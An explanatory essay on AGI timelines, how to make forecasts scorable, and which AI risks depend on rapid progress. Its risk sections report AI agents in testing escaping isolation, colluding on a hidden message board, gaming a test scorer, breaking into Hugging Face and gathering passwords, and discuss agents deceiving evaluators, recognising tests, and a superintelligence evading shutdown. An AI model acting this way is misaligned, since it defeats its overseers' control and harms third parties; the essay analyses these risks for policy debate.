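# Whether AI risk depends on rapid progress, and how to test the claim that AGI is near

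## What it means to say that AGI is near

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people do. Researchers have no agreed test for it, and their forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades. This has become a policy dispute between those who think governments must act urgently because AGI is close and those who think governments should wait until somebody has shown that it is.

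Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will likely arrive in 2027. If so, they argue, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause the most advanced AI development or slow it substantially. Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, argues against writing rules before people understand the technology better, because "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Yet Hassabis also expects AGI within two to three years. So some people who want to wait before regulating AI also think AGI is near, though they may not mean the same thing by "AGI" as those who call for urgent action.

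### One name, several milestones

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, collects eight definitions of AGI and related concepts. OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at human level or above, but does not specify how much counts as "most". The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define it as matching a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, such as reasoning and memory. On their scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Other definitions require AI that can do nearly all AI research without people, or AI that forms and pursues complex goals of its own.

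Transformative AI is a different sort of milestone because it is defined by its effects. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky defined it as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters often take this to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. A company could build AGI without transforming the economy if it kept the system in the laboratory, and a collection of narrower systems could transform the economy even if none of them was AGI.

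The claim that AGI is near is about both how far AI capability is from AGI and how quickly that gap is closing. Fast progress alone does not establish it, because the remaining gap could still be large. Capability and pace are also separate from diffusion, meaning how widely people use AI. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's model put the capability of the best AI at 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmark scores into one number, and the pace of improvement at 15 points a year. Neither figure measures how many firms have changed the way they work.

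Widespread use of a technology can lag far behind its capability. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, so the old lags may be a poor guide. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on work until 2045, and both could be right.

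### What forecasters currently claim

To be testable, the claim that AGI is near must specify a milestone, a date and a probability. Suppose someone says in 2026 that AGI is near, and 2030 passes without anything most people would call AGI. If the claim left out those details, the speaker can still say that "near" meant 2035, that the systems of 2030 are already AGI, or that AGI was only ever a strong possibility. A forecast of when a milestone will arrive is called a timeline, and the best way to state one is as probabilities over a range of dates.

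Few public claims have all three parts, but one by Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, comes close. Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which could also achieve exceptional feats such as developing new scientific theories. He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Full AGI would follow three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

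Steve Newman, a writer on AI, set a much higher bar around the start of 2025 in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* Newman defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs. He described a fast scenario and a slow one but assigned no probability to either. Even in the fast scenario, he found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without several lucky breakthroughs. In the slow one, the overall order of things has not changed drastically by 2035.

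The most carefully specified milestone comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). The survey asked when most of the panel would agree that a commercially available AI system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of each occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050.

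The experts' even-odds date of 2050 assumes that AGI comes this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The same calculation gives about a 20% chance by 2039, the experts' 25% date. Without that assumption, the even-odds date lies somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

The AI Futures Project forecasts narrower milestones inside AI companies. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave a forecast for the Automated Coder, and in November the group gave one for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

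| Who | Milestone | Headline date | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI": can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | By 2028, with a chance of 50% | December 2025 |
| Demis Hassabis, in Kanchwala | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years, so about 2028 or 2029; no probability | October 2026 |
| Steve Newman | Can cost-effectively replace people in over 95% of economic activity | Hard to imagine before the end of 2028, even on the fast path | Around the start of 2025 |
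| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, within a cost cap | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 | Survey of April–May 2026, published in June |
| AI Futures Project, in Lifland and colleagues | Automated Coder: the leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools | Medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) | August 2026 |
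| AI Futures Project, in Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development | November 2026 |

The August forecast for the Automated Coder is already out of date. A company that could do without its human researchers could presumably do without its human programmers too, so the November forecast implies earlier dates for coding. Both milestones also depend on what a company would prefer in a hypothetical choice, which outsiders will find hard to check.

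Much of the spread in the dates comes from forecasting different milestones. The best evidence is from people who have dated more than one milestone, because the forecasters are the same. In the survey that produced the 2050 median, the median expert also gave even odds that by 2030 AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The same panel's dates for the two milestones are thus twenty years apart.

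Wording alone can move the answers even further. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues review, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for "full automation of labor". The two sound like nearly the same event, so the 69-year gap is probably due as much to how people respond to the phrasing as to any real difference in difficulty. This is a reason to distrust the precise years in both answers.

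Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, though. In November Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* defines this milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That requires at least as much ability as the panel's milestone, which the panel's experts give about a 20% chance of being reached by 2039. The forecasts also differ because the panel answered half a year earlier, its question includes a cost cap and a vote, and the AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody slows development down. But those differences probably do not explain a gap of more than a decade, so the two groups also disagree about how soon AI will be this capable. Neither group deserves automatic deference. Hassabis and Legg are not the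 only forecasters with a stake in the subject, and *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters were among those who most underestimated the past 18 months.

### Turning "It's soon" into a claim that can fail

Hassabis summarized the October forecast as "It's soon." Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from autumn 2025, is a good model for making such a statement precise. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood turned this prediction into three tests. Powerful AI should be able to fully or almost fully automate AI research and development; the remote part of scientific research at most companies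 and laboratories in the relevant fields; and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can do none of these at the start of July 2027, the prediction was false.

The claim "It's soon" can be treated the same way, starting with the milestone. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, but nobody can observe that full range directly. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", which would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and check whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The pass mark is clear, but the test covers one ability at the very top of the range, and a system could pass it and still be very bad at running a payroll department. The Forecasting Research Institute's wording is a better proxy because it covers far more of human work, although it leaves out abilities that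 nobody pays for.

A majority of the institute's panel decides whether its milestone has been reached. This guarantees an answer, although strictly speaking it measures expert opinion. Only systems on sale count toward the milestone. Redwood Research noticed that if a company keeps its strongest AI to itself, the public may learn late that a prediction has come true.

The forecast needs a calendar date, because "two to three years" moves forward each time someone repeats it. Counting three years from the statement puts the deadline at the end of October 2029. Earlier in 2026, Hassabis had said three to five years.

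Anyone who claims that AGI is near should also state the conditions on which the claim depends. Until August 2026 the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of its authors had assumed that they did not. The group then decided to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as technically feasible. That is a reasonable choice, but a forecaster can excuse almost any missed forecast by saying that someone slowed development down, unless the forecaster defined beforehand what would count as a slowdown.

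Last comes the probability, which Hassabis did not give. Redwood Research met the same gap. Some of Anthropic's statements sounded like more than 50% ("we expect") and others like a substantial chance ("could"), so it assumed about 50%. With that figure borrowed, the claim reads:

> There is a 50% chance that by 31 October 2029 a company will sell an AI system that meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, and that most of the institute's panel will agree that it does. The forecast lapses if governments or the leading companies halt frontier training for six months or more before then.

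If Hassabis rejects the stand-in milestone, the six months or the 50%, he could supply a better one. Unlike "It's soon", which contradicted nobody, the current version contradicts the panel, whose experts put the chance at about 20% even ten years later.

The remaining weakness is the wait until 2029. Interim predictions can provide evidence against a forecast sooner. For Anthropic's prediction, Redwood Research worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to estimate what should happen first. AI would make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September, then do virtually all research engineering by December.

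### Scoring a forecast once the date has passed

If AGI has not arrived by the deadline, a 50% forecast was not thereby wrong, since it gave the same chance to either outcome. Forecasters therefore score probabilities by how far they lay from what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question its common form is

Brier score = (p − o)²

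where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened by the deadline and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time.

In autumn 2025, Redwood Research put the chance that Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 would come true at about 6%, against the 50% it attributed to Anthropic. If powerful AI does not arrive by then, Redwood Research scores 0.06² = 0.0036 and Anthropic scores 0.25, where lower is better. If it does arrive, Redwood Research scores 0.94² = 0.88 and Anthropic still scores 0.25. Compared with a 50% forecast, Redwood Research's more confident forecast therefore improves the score by about 0.25 if powerful AI does not arrive in time and worsens it by about 0.63 if it does.

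This penalty encourages forecasters to report the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who says p will receive an average penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction raises the expected penalty.

A single result is still weak evidence because luck plays a large part in it, so forecasters average their scores over many questions. Few AGI forecasts have resolved, which Sarma and colleagues count among the field's main weaknesses. Stating probabilities for several dates gives more claims to score. Kokotajlo's August forecast for the Automated Coder gave 10% by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030, and the first of these can be scored almost immediately. The panel's median of 2050 is harder to score because it is conditional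 on AGI arriving before 2100. If AGI has not arrived by 2050, nobody can score that forecast until it does or the century ends. The unconditional version, roughly 40% by 2050, can be scored in 2050.

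## Which AI risks depend on fast progress

Some AI risks depend on fast progress, but others would remain even if every forecast of AGI by 2030 turned out to be wrong. Present systems can already do some kinds of harm. Other harm builds up over years, as people hand more of their work and decisions to AI. Very capable AI could be dangerous whenever somebody builds it, whether in 2030 or 2070. Only the harm that occurs because people and institutions have no time to adapt requires fast change by definition.

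These four classes overlap, but they are worth separating because someone who expects slow progress has good reason to worry less about some of them and hardly any reason to worry less about others.

### Harm that present systems can do

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the independent AI evaluator METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, found that the agents had coordinated for several days on an unauthorized message board.

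OpenAI had given the agents a very hard test of hacking ability, with fewer safeguards than it puts on its public products. It meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another, but they got around both restrictions. About 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026). In their written reasoning, the agents' most common motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They gained nothing by it, because most of them already had the answers they needed and the scorer did not include the extra check they were trying to get past, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

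OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on July 20, four days after Hugging Face made it public. The damage was limited. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. The incident is therefore evidence that current agents can do unauthorized harm, but much weaker evidence that they could do catastrophic harm.

None of this required further progress in AI, because the models responsible already existed on the day of the break-in. OpenAI also expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, which they could do even if the most advanced models stopped improving. The speed at which the agents acted did matter, but that is separate from how fast AI improves. Hundreds of agents took up the attack within hours, and OpenAI concludes that safeguards must work as fast as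 the agents do.

People can also deliberately misuse present systems. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who expect AI to change the economy slowly, accept this in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They tie AI's effect on jobs to diffusion, because companies first have to build products around a new ability, reorganize their work and deal with regulation. An attacker can skip all of these steps, so they tie the risk of misuse to the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given ability helps attackers or defenders more.

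Slow diffusion could make misuse worse. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly defended and tend to adopt new tools late, while an attacker can use a tool the day it appears. Attackers had a similar advantage in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defences eventually caught up, and Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience so that this happens again. They also point out that some attacks need much more than AI. Making a biological weapon still requires materials, equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from a text.

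### Harm that accumulates

Most writing about AI catastrophe concerns what Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls decisive risk, the risk of a single abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The other type is accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions come from many AI systems that each damage part of society, and damage in one part weakens the others, whereas a decisive catastrophe begins with one superintelligent system whose influence reaches almost everywhere. Accumulative risk resembles climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

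Kasirzadeh's example takes place in 2040. Fake images and targeted propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, household devices are full of security holes, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Civilization survives this until an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People no longer trust their sources of information, which makes order harder to restore, and governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars.

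A collapse of this kind requires damage to occur faster than societies repair it, but it does not require superintelligence or rapid progress in AI. Even a slow stream of problems will eventually add up if societies don't fix each one before the next appears. In the 2040 example, however, speed causes part of the damage, because companies adopt AI too quickly for workers to retrain.

One objection is that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19 as a local crisis that became global. The pandemic shows how far a shock can spread, but the world economy recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage from such a shock would be permanent.

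*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route that does not need a trigger. It starts from two reasons why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The institutions also depend on people, which Kulveit and colleagues think may matter more. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so firms need people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders.

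The argument then runs as follows:

1. AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in more and more roles.
2. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that do not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Nobody has to intend the overall result.
3. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and governments come to live on taxes from AI profits. They then have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Oil-rich states are a partial precedent, because governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens.
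4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies can use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Even remedies can backfire: if the state supports everybody who has lost a job, those people depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

Culture could go the same way. Until now, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful ideologies could become. That limit would not apply to ideas that AI systems can create and pass on by themselves. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people remain rich but lose their say over where society is going, and a worse one, in which people cannot afford land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them.

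This process could take decades, and no step in the argument involves a sudden jump in capability or an AI that plots against anyone. It does require AI that can eventually replace people in almost every role, and institutions that use it widely. So somebody who thinks AGI is far off should also think that complete disempowerment is far off, though the early stages could begin sooner. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that they think AI will take over, so the belief alone that AGI is near could weaken people's position before AI can do the work.

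Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues both portray society as too passive. In their accounts, feedback only makes the problem worse. They say little about conflict or organized resistance, which have often accompanied new technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12, and American screenwriters used collective bargaining and a strike to demand rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also thinks a uniform worldwide slide is unlikely, because the European Union has a stronger tradition of protecting workers than the United States, and China's government tightly controls how companies deploy AI. Jedlička suggests that the expectation of AGI could cause an upheaval large enough to redirect AI development before AGI exists, and calls this a "social singularity".

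The critique is convincing against the idea of a smooth and inevitable decline, but it leaves the mechanism mostly intact. Jedlička accepts that some paths could end in disempowerment, that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and that an AI takeover remains possible. The historical cases also only partly support the critique, since the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt, but expect governments with AI surveillance and AI police to be able to prevent it.

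Whether resistance works probably depends on when it happens. A strike, for example, puts pressure on an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. Slower progress would give people more time to organize while they still have that leverage, so pace affects accumulating harm even though the harm can occur without rapid progress. But slower progress could also reduce resistance, because people may get used to gradual change instead of resisting it.

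### Harm from very capable AI, whenever it arrives

The case for decisive risk depends on how capable AI systems become. Kasirzadeh traces it to two theses from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system with any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal, so greater intelligence does not guarantee better aims. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone because people might switch it off and their bodies contain material it could use.

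Developers could give a system such a goal by accident, and *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this could happen. The rewards that developers use in training capture what they want only imperfectly, and training never covers every situation the system will meet later.

This reasoning does not depend on a date or a rate of progress. A catastrophe could be sudden even if progress were slow, because a system that took fifty years to develop could still do its damage within a week.

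Current evidence for the reasoning is mixed. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face break-in a month later mostly fits these findings, since the agents were trying to pass a test. But OpenAI found that some of them stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. That looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale, though it is still far from seeking lasting power.

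If dangerous systems are decades away, leaving the problem for later may seem reasonable. The usual reply is that making them safe could also take decades. If the systems arrive in year A and the safety work takes S years, the work has to start by

latest starting year = A − S

If the median forecast of 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts is right, safety work that takes 20 years has to start by 2030, and work that takes 30 years should have started in 2020.

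Planning around a median is also risky, because AGI could easily come earlier. Even the same experts' comparatively slow forecasts imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and safety work that begins now and takes 15 years will not finish until 2041. This comparison assumes that AI becomes dangerous when it meets the panel's definition of AGI, but the danger could begin earlier or later.

S is the weak point, because nobody knows how long the work will take. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power improves capabilities but will not by itself solve safety problems, some of which need breakthroughs. They also cite an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. These are good reasons to think the work is difficult and neglected, but they do not show that it will take decades. Bengio and colleagues do not know whether technical work can solve the problems in time.

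Starting early may also achieve less than the formula suggests. Nobody in 2006 could have tested ways of monitoring the agents of 2026, because those agents didn't exist. The Hugging Face break-in gave researchers about 1,300 agent transcripts to study, and earlier theory could not have replaced them. Future researchers may also have AI to help them. But some work is hard to compress into the last few years, such as training specialists, building competent regulators and negotiating treaties. So the argument for starting early is strong for slow work that will be useful whatever form advanced AI takes, but weak for work that depends on the details of systems nobody has built.

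### Harm from speed itself

Some harms, such as job losses from automation, would shrink or disappear if the same changes came more slowly. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, nearly 40% of existing jobs disappear between the late 2020s and 2040, or about 3.3% of the original number each year. If a working life lasts about forty years, roughly 2.5% of workers retire each year, so retirement alone could not absorb the losses and employers would have to dismiss people in mid-career. Spread over forty years, the same losses come to 1% a year, and employers could in principle avoid dismissals by not replacing everyone who retires. Young people would still need other jobs. If those jobs never appear, slower change only postpones the harm, which then belongs with the harms that accumulate.

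Culture and law also take time to adjust. Kulveit and colleagues point out that society took decades to become more aware of the dangers of spam, online radicalization and social media addiction. AI could produce persuasive but harmful ideas faster than people learn to resist them, even if it only gave people what appealed to them. Slow regulation can speed up the replacement of workers, because employers have to comply with minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes when they hire people but face few equivalent costs when they use AI.

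In these cases, the speed of adoption matters more than the speed of AI progress. AI could improve very quickly and still do little of this harm if firms and governments took decades to start using it, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect. AI companies are an important exception because they can use a new model in their own research as soon as they build it.

### The intelligence explosion, premise by premise

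That exception is the starting point for the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and progress keeps speeding up. The mathematician Irving J. Good described the possibility in the 1960s. The argument that such an explosion poses a risk depends on five premises.

1. **AI can do nearly all of the work of AI research.** This is a claim about capability, and "nearly all" matters. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people take as long as before over the other 10%, research goes at most ten times as fast. That would still be an enormous change, but the remaining human work would set a ceiling on it.

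2. **Doing this work with AI makes progress faster.** Research also needs experiments, which take time and scarce computing chips. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2024 that AI assistants were already helping to automate programming, data collection and chip design. Such help speeds up particular tasks, and researchers have to measure separately whether it speeds up progress as a whole.

3. **Each improvement makes the next one come sooner.** Better AI does better research, but research also tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. The explosion happens only if the first effect is stronger than the second.

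4. **The process continues far beyond human ability.** Bengio and colleagues see no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level, and AI has long been better than people at some narrow tasks, such as predicting how proteins fold. This suggests that human ability is not a ceiling. It does not tell us how far AI could improve itself before it ran short of chips, electricity or data.

5. **Safety work and human decisions do not keep up, and nobody stops the process.** AI might speed up safety research too, and governments might intervene. Jedlička criticizes a 2025 model of self-improving AI, by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, because it assumes that nothing except limited resources disturbs the process.

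If all five are true, AI could go from being manageable to being uncontrollable before people have time to correct their mistakes.

Most of the mathematical interest is in whether each improvement comes sooner than the last. Suppose that AI's ability to do research takes d years to double for the first time, and that every later doubling takes f times as long as the one before it. Then, for any f other than 1,

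time for n doublings = d × (1 − fⁿ) / (1 − f)

As an illustration, suppose AI's research ability takes one year to double the first time. If each doubling then takes 80% as long as the previous one (f = 0.8), ten doublings take about four and a half years, and the last takes less than two months. If every doubling takes a year (f = 1), ten take ten years. If each takes 10% longer than the last (f = 1.1), ten take about sixteen years. AI ends up about a thousand times as good at research in all three cases, but only f = 0.8 is an explosion. The time taken depends heavily on f, which nobody knows well.

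The argument from an intelligence explosion therefore depends on the pace of progress, while the risk from very capable AI in general does not. If AI did all AI research but each advance took as long as the one before, the explosion argument would fail. AI could still become dangerous, but people would have more time to notice problems between advances.

The argument for an intelligence explosion does not assume that progress is fast today. Progress could be slow until 2060 and then explode once AI became able to do the research. Slow progress now probably delays the point at which an explosion could begin, but it does not show that one won't happen. Slow progress would be more reassuring if its cause were an obstacle that AIs doing the research would also face, such as a shortage of electricity.

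### How much of the dispute is about speed

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) offer some evidence in *Why They Disagree* on how often arguments about AI risk are really about pace. They used AI models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026, then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs.

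The researchers traced these conflicts to root disagreements, the ones that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. On average, 40.1% of the roots were about causes and effects, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about facts and 11.1% about values. In the debate over jobs, 47.8% of the roots were about forecasts.

These figures do not count disagreements about speed separately. Some of the forecasts concern other things, and some of the disagreements about causes involve speed. Comparing two guests is more informative. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks gradual development will keep the risks manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. One underlying disagreement is whether AI capability will increase gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and settling it would resolve four others.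 Two other underlying disagreements would remain: whether beneficial AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether past success with countermeasures is any guide to dangers that allow no second chance.

The wider set of interviews gives a similar impression. Among the pessimists' main arguments, 14 chains of reasoning rely on a misaligned superintelligence with no place for humans in its goals, which could happen at any pace. Another 11 rely on technology outrunning human oversight, which depends on speed. Among the optimists' arguments, 10 chains rely on there being no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and 6 on the idea that AI lacks harmful drives because people design it. The guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, so the exact counts mean little. Still, better evidence about pace would probably settle a large part of the dispute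 and leave another large part unresolved.

The table shows what each class of risk requires in terms of pace, capability and diffusion. Harm from speed has two rows because the intelligence explosion has different requirements from the other harms in that class.

| Class of risk | Pace | Capability | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that present systems can do | Not required, though fast progress gives defenders less time | Existing systems are enough | Attackers need not wait for it; slow adoption by defenders can make the harm worse |
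| Harm that accumulates | Not required, though slower progress leaves more time for repair and resistance | No superintelligence required; complete disempowerment requires AI that can replace people in almost every role | Essential |
| Harm from very capable AI | Not required, though it affects whether safety work finishes in time | Essential | Not essential, though wide use would give a dangerous system more influence |
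| Harm from speed: jobs, culture and law | Matters mainly if adoption follows quickly | Enough to replace many workers or shape public opinion | Essential, and it has to be fast |
| Harm from speed: intelligence explosion | Essential, and it has to keep increasing | Enough to do nearly all AI research | Use inside one AI company could be enough |

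## Whether policy should wait for evidence that AGI is near

Waiting for evidence that AGI is near makes sense only for measures whose value depends on AGI being near. A rule requiring companies to report break-ins by their AI agents is useful now, whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2060. Public discussion often fails to separate these two kinds of measures. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) writes in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improving AI is near, and that he increasingly doubts this is the right discussion to have.

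For measures that do depend on the timing, governments face what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench rules that don't work or that do harm if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to those risks in the meantime. The report, which over 100 experts helped to write, recommends no particular policy.

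### Dealing with problems as they appear

In a 2022 essay, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, the economist Robin Hanson made a general case for waiting. Hanson starts from the premise that AI may develop much as energy and transport did, with many competing firms selling systems of similar ability. The systems would improve no faster than customers could put them to use, and people would fix most problems as they came up. This scenario allows for very capable AI but excludes "lumpy" progress, in which a single discovery lifts one team's AI far above all the others. Small fields often advance in jumps, but Hanson argues that the jumps even out across a field as wide as mental work.

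Competition would then limit the harm from AI, much as it limits the harm from people. Workers can leave a bad employer, and rival armies deter each other. If a taxi company's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the company would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole company and stopped answering to its investors could do more damage, but Hanson compares this to a coup by human managers, which societies already know how to handle. Liability insurance would cover harm to bystanders.

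Hanson also sees little point in paying for safety work early. Engineers have usually had to understand a system in detail before they could control it, and nobody understands future AI that well. Money invested now could also pay for more work later. At a real return of 5% a year, a dollar invested for ten years buys $1.63 worth of analysis. If a dollar of analysis is equally useful early or late, investing first is better when the chance that the analysis will still come in time is above 1/1.63, or about 61%. If late analysis is more useful, as Hanson expects, the chance can be lower.

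In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that laws, regulators and treaties take too long to set up to wait until the problem appears, which may be sooner than anyone expects. Progress can take people by surprise even if it looks smooth in hindsight. Before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, including Bengio, thought that abilities like its own were decades away.

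Bengio also doubts that well-behaved AIs would keep dangerous ones in check, because that would work only if defending were about as easy as attacking. An AI could prepare a biological weapon in secret and release it all at once, and defenders would start looking for a cure only after the release.

Hanson wrote that he was not especially threatened by somebody else losing control of their own firm. But when OpenAI lost control of its agents in July 2026, the victim was another company, Hugging Face. The damage was probably small enough for ordinary liability to cover, so the incident still fits Hanson's comparison with cars and aeroplanes, but liability would not help with a loss too large for any company or insurer to pay.

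### Later chances to step in

Some people accept that a superintelligent AI could be dangerous but expect several chances to stop it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this reasoning from articles and interviews:

1. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, people would have to pass several checkpoints.
2. Among other things, they would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction and fail to shut it down.
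3. At any checkpoint, people could intervene.
4. So people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions along the way.

The psychologist Steven Pinker's version is three words long: "don't build one".

Swoboda and colleagues are not convinced by the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. Such a system would by definition be far better than people at almost everything, including planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems it had not been given, and copy itself elsewhere before anyone tried to turn it off. This argument depends heavily on the definition, so it applies less to an AI that is dangerous but not overwhelmingly capable, which people might well be able to turn off.

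The checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising, and a policy of waiting relies on it entirely. People would have to recognize that they were about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to stop. Recognizing the danger may be getting harder. Bengio and colleagues found in the 2026 safety report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

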